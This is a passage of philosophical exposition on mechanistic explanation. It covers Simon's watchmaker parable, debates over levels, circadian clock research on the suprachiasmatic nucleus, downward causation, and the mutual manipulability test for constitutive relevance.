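The procedure is of little use unless the parts of a system have parts of their own. The best-known argument for expecting this is Simon's parable of two watchmakers in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). Tempus and Hora both make watches with 1,000 parts, and interruptions often force them to put down their work. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts each, then combines ten of these into a larger unit, and finally combines ten of the larger units into a watch. If someone interrupts him, he loses only the unit he was working on.

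We can work out how much this saves. Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker is adding any one piece, and let E(n) be the average number of times he must add a piece to complete a unit of n pieces. He must first get n − 1 pieces into place and then add one more. With probability p an interruption spoils this last addition, and he has to start again, so

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + pE(n).

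Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = [(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1]/p.

Suppose p is 0.01. For Tempus, n is 1,000, and he must add a piece about 2.3 million times to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself, which makes 111 units of ten pieces. Each takes him about 10.6 additions, so the whole watch takes about 1,170. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own estimate, quoted in Hapgood's *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016), is about 4,000 times, roughly twice what the exact calculation gives.

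Simon concluded that complex systems are likely to be "nearly decomposable", meaning they divide into units whose parts interact much more with one another than with anything outside the unit. Where these units contain smaller units of the same sort, investigators can keep explaining each unit by its parts and expect to find another set of interacting parts at each level down.

But Hora's advantage depends heavily on p. If an interruption spoils only one addition in a thousand, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,120, so Hora is only one and a half times as fast. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because he has only 1,000 pieces to add and Hora has 1,110. The parable also assumes that an unfinished watch falls apart completely, which is the worst case for Tempus.

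Another objection, raised by William Bechtel and Robert Stufflebeam in 2001, is that watches do not reproduce and evolution doesn't assemble organisms one part after another. Povich and Craver reply that this misses Simon's point, which is that nearly decomposable systems are more stable under random disturbances. If an organism's components are largely independent, one can be damaged or repaired without upsetting the rest. This is a reasonable defence of Simon's conclusion, but it makes the calculation less important, because the calculation only concerns how long it takes to build something. We need separate evidence from biology to show that organisms with independent components survive better.

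Even then, the argument shows only that nesting is likely. Povich and Craver accept that some mechanisms have no intermediate levels. In a regular network of simple nodes, for example, there may be no groups of nodes that interact mainly among themselves, so decomposing the network leads straight from the whole to the nodes. The network is still a mechanism, because its nodes interact in an organised way, but it has no intermediate levels to make it easier to understand.

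### Hippocampi and horses

Each cascade starts from a particular phenomenon, so its levels apply only within that cascade. The hippocampus and the kidney therefore have no common scale, and for the same reason Povich and Craver see no sense in asking whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses. A horse's hippocampus may be at a lower level than the horse's finding its way home, because it contributes to that, but a mouse's hippocampus and a horse are not parts of any common mechanism.

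Nerve cells of a certain type are at a lower level than a hippocampus only where they are parts of its mechanisms. Saying in general that such cells are at a lower level than hippocampi can hide this restriction, because, as Craver points out, cells of the same type also occur outside the hippocampus, where they are not parts of its mechanisms.

The philosopher Markus Eronen thinks that levels as local as this aren't really levels. In *No Levels, No Problems*, Eronen (2013) takes his examples from the retina, where cells called rods and cones turn light into electrical signals. Both kinds of cell contain ion channels of the same type. On the account he criticises, there is no answer to whether a channel in a rod is at the same level as a channel in a cone, because they are parts of different components. Yet we would naturally say that they are at the same level, since they do corresponding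 jobs in the same system.

A rod's outer segment, which captures light and may contain billions of light-sensitive molecules, is a component of the mechanism that responds to light. So is a single sodium ion. Neither is part of an intermediate component that would put it at a lower level, so the two seem to be at the same level, although they differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

Eronen also finds a conflict with Craver and Bechtel's 2007 argument that causes operate only within a level, and that apparent causation between levels is a matter of parts making up wholes. When a rod signals to the next cell, glutamate molecules from inside the rod bind to sites on the other cell's receptors. The molecules and the sites are parts of different components, so on Craver and Bechtel's view they are not at the same level, yet they plainly act on one another.

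Eronen proposes replacing talk of levels with two simpler ideas, composition (what is part of what) and scale (how large things are or how fast they happen). The two channels are then similar in scale, the outer segment and the ion are not, and neither pair is related as part and whole. Eronen adds that neuroscientists talk about levels less often than Craver suggests, and cites two standard review articles, one on memory consolidation and one on LTP, that explain their subjects without mentioning levels.

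Craver replies that "same level" doesn't mean much. At most, it means that two things belong to the same mechanism and neither is part of the other. He acknowledges an odd consequence, which Lindley Darden pointed out to him. In a heating system, the boiler is at the same level as the thermostat, since neither contains the other. By the same test, the boiler is also at the same level as the metal strip inside the thermostat, even though the strip is a level below the thermostat. Craver thinks this is a problem only for someone who expects every item to have a unique place in a ranking. The important relation is between a part and its whole, and that requires knowing only when things are at different levels.

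This reply succeeds as a defense of using levels in explanation, because no step in the procedure requires us to compare a channel in a rod with a channel in a cone. We need to know that the hippocampus contributes to navigation, that synaptic changes contribute to the map, and that receptors contribute to those changes, which are all relations between parts and wholes. Eronen himself accepts that explanations in neuroscience refer to things throughout this hierarchy.

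But he is right that if "same level" means so little, it can't serve as a test of which things can act on one another. A better test is whether they overlap. Glutamate can act on a receptor because neither contains the other, whereas a retina can't act from outside on a rod it contains. Craver and Eronen both accept this, so their remaining disagreement is largely about the word "level". Povich and Craver describe mechanistic levels as a "distillate" of the ordinary concept, without its problematic commitments. Eronen worries that people who keep the word will bring those commitments back without noticing.

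### Where the steps end

In practice, investigators stop when they have answered the question they started with. Someone who wants to know how the mouse's synapses change can take it as given that NMDA receptors open under certain conditions. A protein chemist may start from that fact and ask how the receptor opens. *Explanation in Neuroscience 3* adds that investigators may also go further when they meet a puzzle that nobody can solve without breaking the lowest parts into their components. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, for instance, went no lower than changes in the membrane's conductance, which later researchers explained by ion channels.

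Stopping the decomposition at certain parts therefore doesn't imply that those parts can't be divided further. Povich and Craver say that decomposition can continue until we run out of divisions that are relevant or of practical interest. For example, the atomic nuclei in the thermostat's strip contain protons and neutrons, but taking the nuclei apart would add nothing to an explanation of why the strip bends.

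Whether the steps must end somewhere, regardless of our interests, is a question for physics. Mechanistic explanation needs parts that we can tell apart, each with its own properties, such as a definite location. Quantum mechanics casts doubt on whether the smallest things are like this. Because every mechanism ultimately depends on the smallest things, mechanistic explanations may seem to lack a foundation.

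Kuhlmann and Glennan (2014), in *On the Relation between Quantum Mechanical and Neo-Mechanistic Ontologies and Explanatory Strategies*, argue that this worry is unfounded for ordinary mechanisms. They appeal to decoherence, in which a quantum system's interactions with its surroundings suppress its quantum effects, so that it behaves for practical purposes like an object with definite properties. This is why ion channels and metal strips can serve as parts even if quantum mechanics is true of everything. Povich and Craver explain that, on this view, every phenomenon in the ordinary, "classical" domain has a lowest classical level, where its mechanistic explanation ends. Because decoherence depends on local conditions, that level is deeper for some phenomena than for others.

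At the quantum level, even a full description of the parts may not be enough to explain what the whole does. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles whose results always agree when a property called spin is measured along a certain direction, and other pairs whose results always disagree. According to quantum mechanics, a single particle from either kind of pair, considered alone, is in exactly the same state, with an even chance of each result. We therefore can't tell which kind of pair we have from separate descriptions of the two particles, even if we also know the distance between them. Mechanists normally expect the parts and their organisation to settle what the whole will do, but Povich and Craver accept that this ideal may be out of reach in cases like this.

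Kuhlmann and Glennan think mechanistic explanation can sometimes continue into the quantum domain if we relax the requirement that parts behave like classical objects, and they discuss laser light as one case. But if they are right about where the classical levels end, ordinary explanation by parts stops at different depths for different phenomena, rather than at Oppenheim and Putnam's single bottom layer of particles. A derivation of the kind Nagel described could still go further, because it needs laws and bridge laws but not separate parts.

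## Why must a mechanism also be explained by the larger mechanism that contains it?

Taking a mechanism apart shows how it can do something, but often not when it will do it, what triggers it or what effect it has elsewhere. For example, the thermostat's metal strip didn't by itself explain the regular clicking.

In *Looking down, around, and up* (2009), Bechtel describes research on a mechanism as looking in three directions. Looking down means dividing the mechanism into parts and operations. Looking around means finding out how the parts are arranged and how they affect one another. Looking up means relating the mechanism to its surroundings and to the larger mechanism that contains it, its "embedding mechanism". Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this last task "situating" in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*.

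Whether something is a part of a mechanism or belongs to its surroundings depends on which mechanism we start from. For example, the cells next to a nerve cell belong to its surroundings, but they are parts of the brain region that contains them all.

### What a part is for

We can describe the same heart as distributing oxygen and calories, pumping blood around the body, expelling blood or simply contracting. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, calls only the last description "isolated", because it mentions nothing outside the heart. The others are "contextual", because they place the heart in something larger. A heart can't expel blood without blood, and it can't pump blood around the body unless the veins and arteries connect in the right way. A "constitutive" description explains the contraction by the heart's muscle fibres. Craver advises researchers to look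 up to the larger mechanism for a component's role and down to the component's parts for its mechanism.

Someone can know one of these descriptions without knowing the others. They may know that a spark plug makes sparks but not what the sparks do in an engine, or that something in the engine has to ignite the fuel but not what does.

Craver holds that a contextual description is itself an explanation. He starts from the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that we explain an event by finding its place in a network of causes. For Salmon, we can do this by tracing the causes that came before, as when we blame a man's heart disease on his smoking and diet, or by describing the causes at work inside the thing itself. Craver adds that we can also show what the thing contributes to. For example, we can explain what the heart's contraction does for the body by pointing to the delivery of oxygen. The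 delivery comes after the contraction, and Craver doesn't claim that it produces the contraction, except where there is feedback.

A part's role in a larger mechanism depends on what we want to explain. A heart's thumping contributes nothing to the circulation of blood, but it contributes to a doctor's diagnosis. The larger mechanism doesn't have to benefit anyone, since hardened arteries have a role in the mechanism of heart disease. Explanation "tops off", in Craver's phrase, at whatever we set out to understand, just as it bottoms out where we stop dividing things into parts. Once we have chosen to explain the circulation of blood, whether and how the heart contributes to it is a matter of fact. This is a reply to the objection that a role so dependent on our interests explains little about the heart.

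A mechanism's surroundings can change what it does. This is a stronger reason to study the larger mechanism than the role the smaller one plays in it, because a sceptic could say that knowing the role helps explain why a mechanism matters but not how it behaves. Research on the body's daily clock gives unusually direct evidence of such changes.

### The clock inside a cell

Circadian rhythms are cycles of about a day in living things. They affect processes ranging from protein production to human reaction times. Bechtel and Abrahamsen list three facts about these rhythms that need explaining. The rhythms continue when an organism has no outside cues to the time. Light and other cues can align them with the local day, which biologists call "entrainment". The cycle's length stays nearly the same over a wide range of temperatures.

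In mammals, the main clock is the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN), a pair of small clusters in the brain just above where the optic nerves meet. Each cluster has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 nerve cells. Animals with a damaged SCN lose their internal rhythms, and the SCN can keep up a rhythm of its own. Researchers learned from these findings where the clock was, but not how it worked.

The answer began with fruit flies. In 1971, Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer identified a gene, *period* or *per*, in which mutations could shorten a fly's daily rhythm, lengthen it or abolish it. In 1990, Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash reported that the gene's messenger RNA, the copy from which a cell makes protein, rose and fell every day. So did the protein itself, called PER, but about eight hours later. Since PER also turned up in the cell's nucleus, where the genes are, they proposed a loop:

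1. The cell copies *per* into messenger RNA.
2. The messenger RNA leaves the nucleus, and the cell uses it to make PER.
3. Some hours later, PER enters the nucleus and slows the copying of its own gene.
4. The PER in the nucleus breaks down, copying speeds up again, and the cycle restarts.

Researchers later found many more parts. In mammals, the proteins CLOCK and BMAL1 together switch on the *Per* and *Cry* genes. The resulting proteins, PER and CRY, join up, enter the nucleus and stop CLOCK and BMAL1 from switching on those genes.

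A loop of this kind doesn't have to produce a rhythm, because the levels might become constant. It has too many interacting steps for anyone to work out the result in their head, so Albert Goldbeter put the reactions into differential equations. In 1995 he showed that the oscillations would continue with biologically plausible values. This was recomposition, as described in the previous section, and it suggested that biologists had explained how a cell can keep time.

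### Cells that keep different times

But single cells are poor clocks. Welsh, Logothetis and colleagues (1995), in *Individual Neurons Dissociated from Rat Suprachiasmatic Nucleus Express Independently Phased Circadian Firing*, separated nerve cells from the SCN of rats and recorded when each one fired. The cells had daily rhythms but were not in step. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, the cells' cycles ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours. Such variation need not come from genetic differences. Hafner, Koeppl and Gonze (2012), in *Effect of Network Architecture on Synchronization and Entrainment Properties*, note that the cells of one SCN oscillate very differently from one another although they all have the same genotype.

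We can estimate what would happen if the cells in an animal ignored one another. Suppose they all start in step, each with a simple wave-like rhythm, and their cycle lengths follow a bell curve around 24 hours with Welsh's standard deviation. The strength of their combined rhythm after t hours, as a fraction of its strength at the start, is about

A(t) = exp(−σ²t²/2), where σ = 2π × 1.2/24² ≈ 0.0131 per hour.

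After three days, the combined rhythm has 64% of its original strength, and after a week only 9%. Every cell still has a rhythm, but the peaks of some now cancel the troughs of others. The fastest and slowest cells in Welsh's recordings would be half a cycle apart after 56 hours. A mouse in constant darkness stays rhythmic for much longer, so something must keep its cells synchronized.

The cells do this by signalling to one another. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report evidence that the cells release and take up the hormone vasoactive intestinal polypeptide, and that each cell adjusts its rhythm to the signals it receives. Welsh, Takahashi and Kay (2010) add in *Suprachiasmatic Nucleus* that input from other cells both synchronises and strengthens the rhythms. Even so, some areas of the SCN peak before others, in a regular pattern.

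Liu, Welsh and colleagues (2007) showed in *Intercellular Coupling Confers Robustness against Mutations in the SCN Circadian Clock* that coupling does more than correct small errors in clocks that already work. They used mice that each lacked one clock gene and tracked the activity of the gene *Per2* by making the cells give off light. They then compared the SCN with separated SCN cells and with tissues from elsewhere in the body.

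Without *Per1* or *Cry1*, neither separated SCN cells nor tissues outside the SCN could sustain a rhythm. Within the SCN, however, interactions among the cells could make up for the missing gene and sustain the rhythm. *Cell Networking Keeps Brain's Master Clock Ticking*, a report on the study from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes the light from single cells without *Cry1*. Some of the cells died after two days, but most stayed alive and showed no rhythm.

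The network couldn't compensate for the loss of every gene, and some genes mattered less than others. Losing *Cry2* or *Per3* changed only the length of the cycle. A healthy rhythm in a mutant SCN also doesn't always show that the network has rescued it. Mice without the *Clock* gene have fairly stable rhythms too, and *NPAS2 Compensates for Loss of CLOCK in Peripheral Circadian Oscillators* gives two possible reasons. The coupling between cells might protect the rhythm, or another protein, NPAS2, might take CLOCK's place inside each cell. Both explanations predict a rhythm in intact SCN tissue, so recordings from that tissue can't settle the question by themselves, which is why the comparison with separated cells is so important in Liu's study.

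Individual cells from mice without *Bmal1* have no circadian rhythm, yet *Emergence of Noise-Induced Oscillations in the Central Circadian Pacemaker* reports an irregular rhythm in the SCN as a whole. The paper uses a mathematical model to show how random fluctuations inside cells, combined with signals between them, could produce this rhythm even if no cell could oscillate by itself. The rhythm was noisy, and mice without *Bmal1* still lose their daily pattern of behaviour, but the result shows that a tissue's rhythm need not come from adding up rhythms in its cells.

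### Daylight and mealtimes

Even with a perfect account of the SCN, we would have to look at the clock's connection to the eyes to explain why a mouse's clock agrees with the sun. In mammals, a light-sensitive protein called melanopsin starts a chain of signals that increases the copying of *per*. In fruit flies, a protein that responds to light instead helps destroy one of PER's partners, which unblocks the copying. In both cases, the lower-level account explains how light can shift the clock, but we couldn't use any facts about genes and proteins to work out when dawn comes.

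The SCN also affects clocks in other organs, such as the liver. Researchers first thought that signals passed in a simple chain from the eyes to the SCN and then to the rest of the body. The other organs seemed to need these signals, because their rhythms faded when the signals stopped. Later recordings of individual cells suggested that the cells may have kept oscillating but drifted out of step, so that only the rhythm of the tissue disappeared. The calculation above helps explain how this could happen.

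The chain also contains loops. Liver clocks respond to mealtimes, and there is evidence that clocks outside the SCN can alter its rhythm. The SCN also seems to affect the light-sensitive proteins in the eye, and so to help control its own input. In such a system, we can't always study the inside first and the surroundings later. *Comments on William Bechtel's “Looking down, around, and up”* (2009) argues more generally that a mechanism's internal organisation may be so closely tied to its context that researchers have to consider both together.

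So the three directions explain different things about the clock. Looking down explains how a cell can generate a cycle and why a mutation changes it. Looking around explains how thousands of unreliable cells can produce one steady rhythm. Looking up explains why this rhythm matches the local day and what it does for the rest of the body.

### How independent are the higher levels?

If each direction supplies facts that the others lack, biologists still need to study whole animals after they find the genes. Bechtel calls this the autonomy of higher-level research. This autonomy is modest, since it is compatible with cells obeying the laws of chemistry and tissues containing only cells and what surrounds them. Bechtel argues that scientists can't simply derive the organisation of the Krebs cycle from knowledge of its parts, and the same applies to a mechanism's surroundings.

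One practical reason is that studying the larger mechanism takes different tools. Konopka and Benzer found *per* by breeding mutant flies, but that method couldn't show whether two SCN cells were in step. To find that out, researchers had to record from many cells over several days. To study entrainment, they had to control when an animal saw light and observe what it did. In *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations*, Bechtel says that higher-level disciplines usually have the tools to find out how mechanisms are organised and what environments they work in. Different tools are only evidence of autonomy, though, since a future instrument might measure everything at once. Someone using it would still have to look at the connections between cells as well as inside them.

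The autonomy is only partial because findings at each level limit what we can reasonably say about the others. If cells had no way to detect a proposed signal, that signal couldn't synchronise them, however well it fitted the behaviour of the whole SCN. Evidence from higher levels can be just as important. If we had only Liu's separated cells, we might think that an animal without *Cry1* would have no daily rhythm, while the intact SCN alone might lead us to think that *Cry1* was unnecessary for keeping time. We need both kinds of evidence to see why these conclusions are wrong.

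A reductionist can reply, as with the Krebs cycle, that a complete physical description would include the hormones, the neighbouring cells and the sunlight. But that description would have to go beyond the molecules in one cell to cover how thousands of cells are connected and when light reaches the eye, which we learn by looking around and up. *Reductive explanation between psychology and neuroscience* (2020) concludes that reductionist strategies become less useful the more an explanation depends on things outside the system. They worked well for the feedback loop inside a cell and much less well for entrainment. Bechtel makes the same point in the title of another paper, *Mechanists Must be Holists Too*.

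### Does the whole act on its parts?

*Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) argues that when scientists and philosophers speak of causes running downwards from a whole to its parts, as many do, they are using shorthand for something less puzzling. An example is the claim that the SCN causes its own cells to keep time.

They analyse an apparent downward cause as a combination of causation, which runs only within a level, and constitution, in which organised parts make up a whole. They call the result a "mechanistically mediated effect". In the SCN, for instance, a cell's neighbours release a hormone that acts on the cell, which is ordinary causation between cells. Changes in the receiving cell's proteins partly make up its response.

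Craver and Bechtel apply the analysis to a series of examples, some of them deliberately silly.

| What seems to happen | Ordinary causes | Part and whole |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills a general | The virus infects her cells and sets off a fatal illness | The virus is much smaller than the general, but it isn't one of her working parts |
| A heart attack kills a general | Her heart stops, and her other tissues fail for lack of oxygen | The failure of her body's mechanisms makes up her death |
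| Pushing a cart moves the hot dogs in it | A man pushes the cart | The hot dogs are inside the cart and travel with it |
| Playing tennis makes a man's cells use more glucose | Nerve signals start a chain of chemical changes | Activity in his nerves and muscles is part of his playing |

The tennis player, Hal, is the most useful case because his cells don't just travel with him, as the hot dogs do with the cart. They change what they are doing. The process has four steps:

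1. Hal begins to play. His playing partly consists of nerve signals reaching his muscles, so the signals are not a later effect of it.
2. The signals make his muscle cells contract. This uses up ATP, a molecule that supplies energy, and turns it into ADP.
3. The extra ADP takes up phosphate from a compound produced late in glycolysis, the series of reactions that breaks down glucose.
4. This lets the earlier reactions proceed, until another molecule of glucose takes a phosphate from ATP and enters the series.

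"Because he started playing tennis" is a correct answer to the question of why Hal's cells are using more glucose. The first step from the tennis to the cells is a relation of constitution, and the remaining steps are ordinary cause and effect. Once we have described these steps, we don't need a separate downward force to explain the change.

### Why not call it causation?

Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for using the word "cause" only for relations within a level. On some theories, a cause passes something, such as energy, to its effect. A whole can't pass anything to its own part, because the two are already in the same place and the whole has anything the part has. Most other theories require cause and effect to be distinct, and a whole is not distinct from its part, just as Lewis's sentence is not distinct from its first half.

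Kim raises another problem, about timing. If a part changes the whole at the same instant that the whole changes the part, each change has to happen before the other can. Supposing a delay would avoid the circle, but the relation would still differ from ordinary causation, which usually works in one direction. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but we can't lower the sun by lengthening the shadow. A whole and its parts depend on each other. Changing the parts changes the whole, and we can't change the whole without changing at least some of its parts. This is puzzling if the relation is causal, but we'd expect it if the parts make up the whole.

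Craver and Bechtel describe none of these reasons as decisive. Philosophers have disputed the rules about timing and direction, and a defender of downward causation could adopt a theory without them or deny that "cause" has a single meaning. Craver and Bechtel answer that this would blur a useful distinction. They borrow an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who found a cookbook that explained microwave ovens. The book correctly said that microwaves make the molecules in food move faster, but then added that the molecules rub together and produce heat by friction, as if the heat were a further effect of the motion that constitutes it.

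Craver and Bechtel also assume, without defending it, that every higher-level cause has a lower-level mechanism. Someone who believes in "spooky" emergence will reject this. Craver and Bechtel reply that a spooky property wouldn't be at a higher mechanistic level, so its effect on a nerve cell would be one distinct thing acting on another, which doesn't raise the puzzle about wholes and parts. They say the same about the hero of *Citizen Kane*, whose loss of his mother and his sled leaves a lasting trace in his brain. Their analysis applies if a mechanism explains what the sled means to him; otherwise, the problem is larger than a question about levels. This reply protects their analysis, but only by leaving the emergentist's main claim unanswered. They also set aside Kim's exclusion argument against higher-level causes of every kind, because they assume that such causes exist.

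### Constraints and control

A better objection is that, even if there is a mechanism at every level, only some facts about it make a difference to the effect. Imagine that an SCN cell receives a daily wave of hormone from thousands of others. If some of them had released a little more and others a little less, so that the cell received the same amount at the same time, it would have responded in the same way. The group's rhythm mattered, but the details of the individual cells were irrelevant. If a cause is whatever makes a difference to an effect, the group's rhythm looks like a better cause than any list of what each cell did.

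This is a good argument for describing the cause at the level of the group, but it doesn't yet show that a whole acts on its own parts, because the cells that send the hormone don't include the cell that receives it. Even if that cell's own signals return to it through its neighbours, they return later, by ordinary causal steps. Craver and Bechtel can therefore accept the group's rhythm as a cause and still deny that the SCN acts on one of its own cells from above.

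Bechtel's own draft lecture, *Reduction and Higher Levels of Organization*, raises a different challenge. It describes mechanisms as imposing constraints that alter how their parts behave. An enzyme by itself will catalyse its reaction whenever it has the materials. But the way a cell links its enzymes lets it make ATP as needed, both in the oxygen-using reactions of the mitochondria and in the reactions that use no oxygen. No enzyme regulates itself like this. In a 2018 paper, Jason Winning and Bechtel went further and based the causal powers of mechanisms on constraints, including ones that change over time. On this view, one mechanism can control another by altering the other's constraints as conditions change.

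A constraint limits what something can do, much as a tin limits where gas molecules can go. Constraints threaten the 2007 analysis if they are causes but do not act like one part pushing another. A mechanism's organisation would then help determine what its parts do, rather than being a fixed background to their interactions. Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, describe a bacterial clock whose organisation changes as it runs. Its three main proteins are KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, and the number of phosphate groups attached to its KaiC molecules indicates the time. At one stage KaiA binds to KaiC and helps it gain phosphate. Later KaiB binds to KaiC, KaiA moves across to KaiB, and KaiC begins to lose phosphate. To understand what KaiC is doing at a given time, we need to know which arrangement it is in.

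But each change of arrangement in this clock consists of proteins binding to other proteins, and a tin confines a gas because molecules bounce off its walls, so both involve only ordinary causes. Control, too, usually relates separate things, like a thermostat and a boiler. Constraints are a strong reason to include organisation in an explanation, but they don't by themselves show that a whole acts on its own parts. A defender of downward causation could insist that limiting what a part can do is a way of causing what it does. Downward causation would then be common in living things, and it would need no forces beyond those acting between the parts and their surroundings.

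## How can one tell that something is a working part?

Every step down in a nested explanation depends on telling a system's working parts from whatever else is inside it. Some things obviously contribute nothing, like the hair of Craver's pool player, but background conditions are harder to classify. A mouse needs oxygen to find a hidden platform, but we wouldn't normally call oxygen part of its memory mechanism. Philosophers call a part "constitutively relevant" to a phenomenon when its operation helps make up that phenomenon.

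### Changing the part, changing the whole

Craver proposed the best-known test for constitutive relevance in 2007. As before, let S be a system and ψ what it does, and let X be something inside S and φ what X does. Craver's test is whether we can change ψ by changing φ, and can also change φ by changing ψ. He calls this "mutual manipulability". Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), restate the two conditions in symbols:

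- If an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- If an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

The functions f and g stand for whatever pattern the experimenters find. Roughly, an ideal intervention changes the first thing without affecting the second by a separate route.

Bicycle brakes show why the test must run in both directions, from the part to the braking and from the braking to the part. *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (Harinen, 2014) points out that a loose mudguard can jam the brakes, but squeezing the brake lever doesn't loosen the mudguard. Braking changes the speedometer's reading, but switching the speedometer off doesn't affect the braking. The brake cable meets both conditions, because it moves when the rider squeezes the lever, and the brakes stop working if someone holds it still.

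In the laboratory, researchers combine three sorts of experiment, each of which can mislead if they rely on it alone.

| Experiment | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Remove or block the part and see whether the phenomenon changes | The part may be only a background condition |
| Stimulation | Activate the part and see whether the phenomenon occurs | The part may be able to produce the phenomenon without normally doing so |
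| Recording | Start the phenomenon and measure what the part does | The part's activity may be only a side effect |

Craver and Bechtel's warning about inhibition applies to the surgical removal of brain tissue as well as to drugs. Brain scans illustrate the problem with recording. More blood flows to some brain regions while a person performs a task, but Craver argues that this extra flow isn't part of the mechanism, because the person could still perform the task without it.

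### Blocking, boosting and recording

The NMDA receptor, which helps start long-term potentiation (LTP), is a good case for the test because researchers have studied it from both directions.

In 1986, Richard Morris and colleagues blocked the receptors in rats by infusing a drug, AP5, into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain. The drug prevented LTP without noticeably affecting ordinary signals between cells in the hippocampus. The treated rats were poor at learning where a hidden platform was, but they learned a visual discrimination normally, so the drug hadn't blinded them or prevented all learning. Other rats received the mirror-image form of the molecule, which has little effect on the receptor. They learned normally, so the infusion itself wasn't the cause.

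AP5 could still have acted on receptors outside the hippocampus. Joe Tsien, Patricio Huerta and Susumu Tonegawa addressed this problem in 1996 with mice that lacked a gene for the receptor only in the main cells of CA1, a region of the hippocampus that receives signals from CA3. The mice grew up without obvious abnormalities. They had no LTP at the CA1 synapses and their spatial memory was poor, but they learned non-spatial tasks normally. In a companion study, Thomas McHugh and colleagues recorded from CA1 cells as mice of this kind moved about. These cells normally fire when the animal is in a particular place, and in the mutant mice they still did, but less precisely. Removing the receptor affected the mouse's map of its surroundings as well as its swimming, as Craver's four-level account predicts.

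Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues tried the opposite change in 1999. They bred mice that made extra amounts of one component of the receptor, which made the receptor more active. The mice showed stronger LTP and did better on several tests of learning and memory. This is only a partial stimulation experiment, because the mice still needed training. A mouse wouldn't learn where the platform is from having its receptors opened at random, since the memory depends on which synapses change.

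All these experiments change the part and observe the whole. In 2006, Jonathan Whitlock and colleagues did the reverse. They trained rats, in a single trial, to avoid a place where they had received an electric shock, and measured what happened in CA1. Transmission grew stronger at some of the recording sites, and glutamate receptors changed as they do after electrically induced LTP. Where learning had already strengthened transmission, electrical stimulation produced less LTP. This suggests that learning and electrical stimulation draw on the same process, and makes it unlikely that LTP is only a product of the laboratory. But the rats were not learning the pool task, and the recordings showed strengthened synapses rather than the receptors opening.

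Later results also made it less clear what the receptor contributes. In 1995, David Bannerman, Morris and colleagues found that AP5 hardly impaired rats that had already learned to find a platform in a different pool. In 2012, Bannerman and colleagues studied mice without NMDA receptors in the main cells of the dentate gyrus and the dorsal part of CA1. These mice learned the ordinary pool task as well as other mice, but had trouble when the pool contained two identical markers and they had to use location to avoid the wrong one. The researchers concluded that receptors in these regions help an animal choose correctly rather than remember places. If so, the receptor is a working part of the mechanism for a different phenomenon than the earlier experiments seemed to show.

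### Why nobody can change only the whole

The criterion also uses a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed not to be causal. Krickel reports in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* that several critics consider this inconsistent. Their objection would apply even if every experiment had agreed.

The theory is James Woodward's. On his account, A causes B if an intervention on A would change B, with other relevant factors held fixed. Something, I, counts as an intervention on A with respect to B only if it meets four conditions:

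1. I causes A.
2. I overrides the other causes of A.
3. Every causal route from I to B goes through A.
4. I is independent of any cause of B that acts by a route that doesn't go through A.

The third condition causes the trouble. To find out whether a barometer's needle causes storms, we have to move the needle by hand. Lowering the air pressure would be a bad test, because it would affect the needle and the weather by separate routes.

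Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that an intervention on a whole can never meet this condition with respect to the parts it changes. A whole can't change unless some of its parts change, so anything that changes the whole also changes a part. There are three ways to draw this:

(A) I → ψ → φ

(B) I → φ → ψ

(C) ψ ← I → φ

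In A the whole causes a change in the part, and in B the part causes a change in the whole. Most mechanists reject both, for the reasons given in the previous section. That leaves C, in which the intervention I affects the part without going through the whole. Such an intervention is "fat-handed", like a finger that presses two piano keys at once.

Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing. Anything that makes the leaves fold, such as a touch, therefore also changes the potassium in the cells, so it isn't an ideal intervention on the movement with respect to the potassium. If the criterion requires an ideal intervention, neither the release of potassium nor anything else in the plant is part of the mechanism.

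This conclusion follows only if every part must pass the test. Craver and colleagues insist that he offered it as a sufficient condition, so anything that passes is a part, but some parts may not pass. This avoids the absurd result, but the original wording still fails because a test that nothing can pass cannot identify any parts.

The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts that parts and wholes cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter object that this causation would be very unusual, since it would act instantly between things that overlap. They prefer to change Woodward's theory in two steps. First, they allow that an intervention on a whole may also act directly on the parts that make it up, as Woodward later suggested. This change alone would make the part and the whole count as causes of each other. Second, they therefore require that the cause change strictly before the effect in at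 least one possible intervention. The folding of the leaves and the changes in the cells overlap in time, so neither counts as a cause of the other.

This makes the theory consistent but leaves a problem with the evidence. If touch affects both the leaves and the cells, it could explain why they change together even if the cells played no part in the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore recommend looking for many ways to make the leaves fold. If the leaves and the cells merely shared a cause, we would expect to eventually find something that folds the leaves without affecting the cells. If every cause of folding also affects some of the proposed parts, the best explanation is that these parts make up the folding. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, discuss a related account, "No De-Coupling", which also treats constitution as the best explanation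 of why nobody can separate changes in the whole from changes in its parts. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) also uses fat-handed interventions to explain relations between levels without causation between them.

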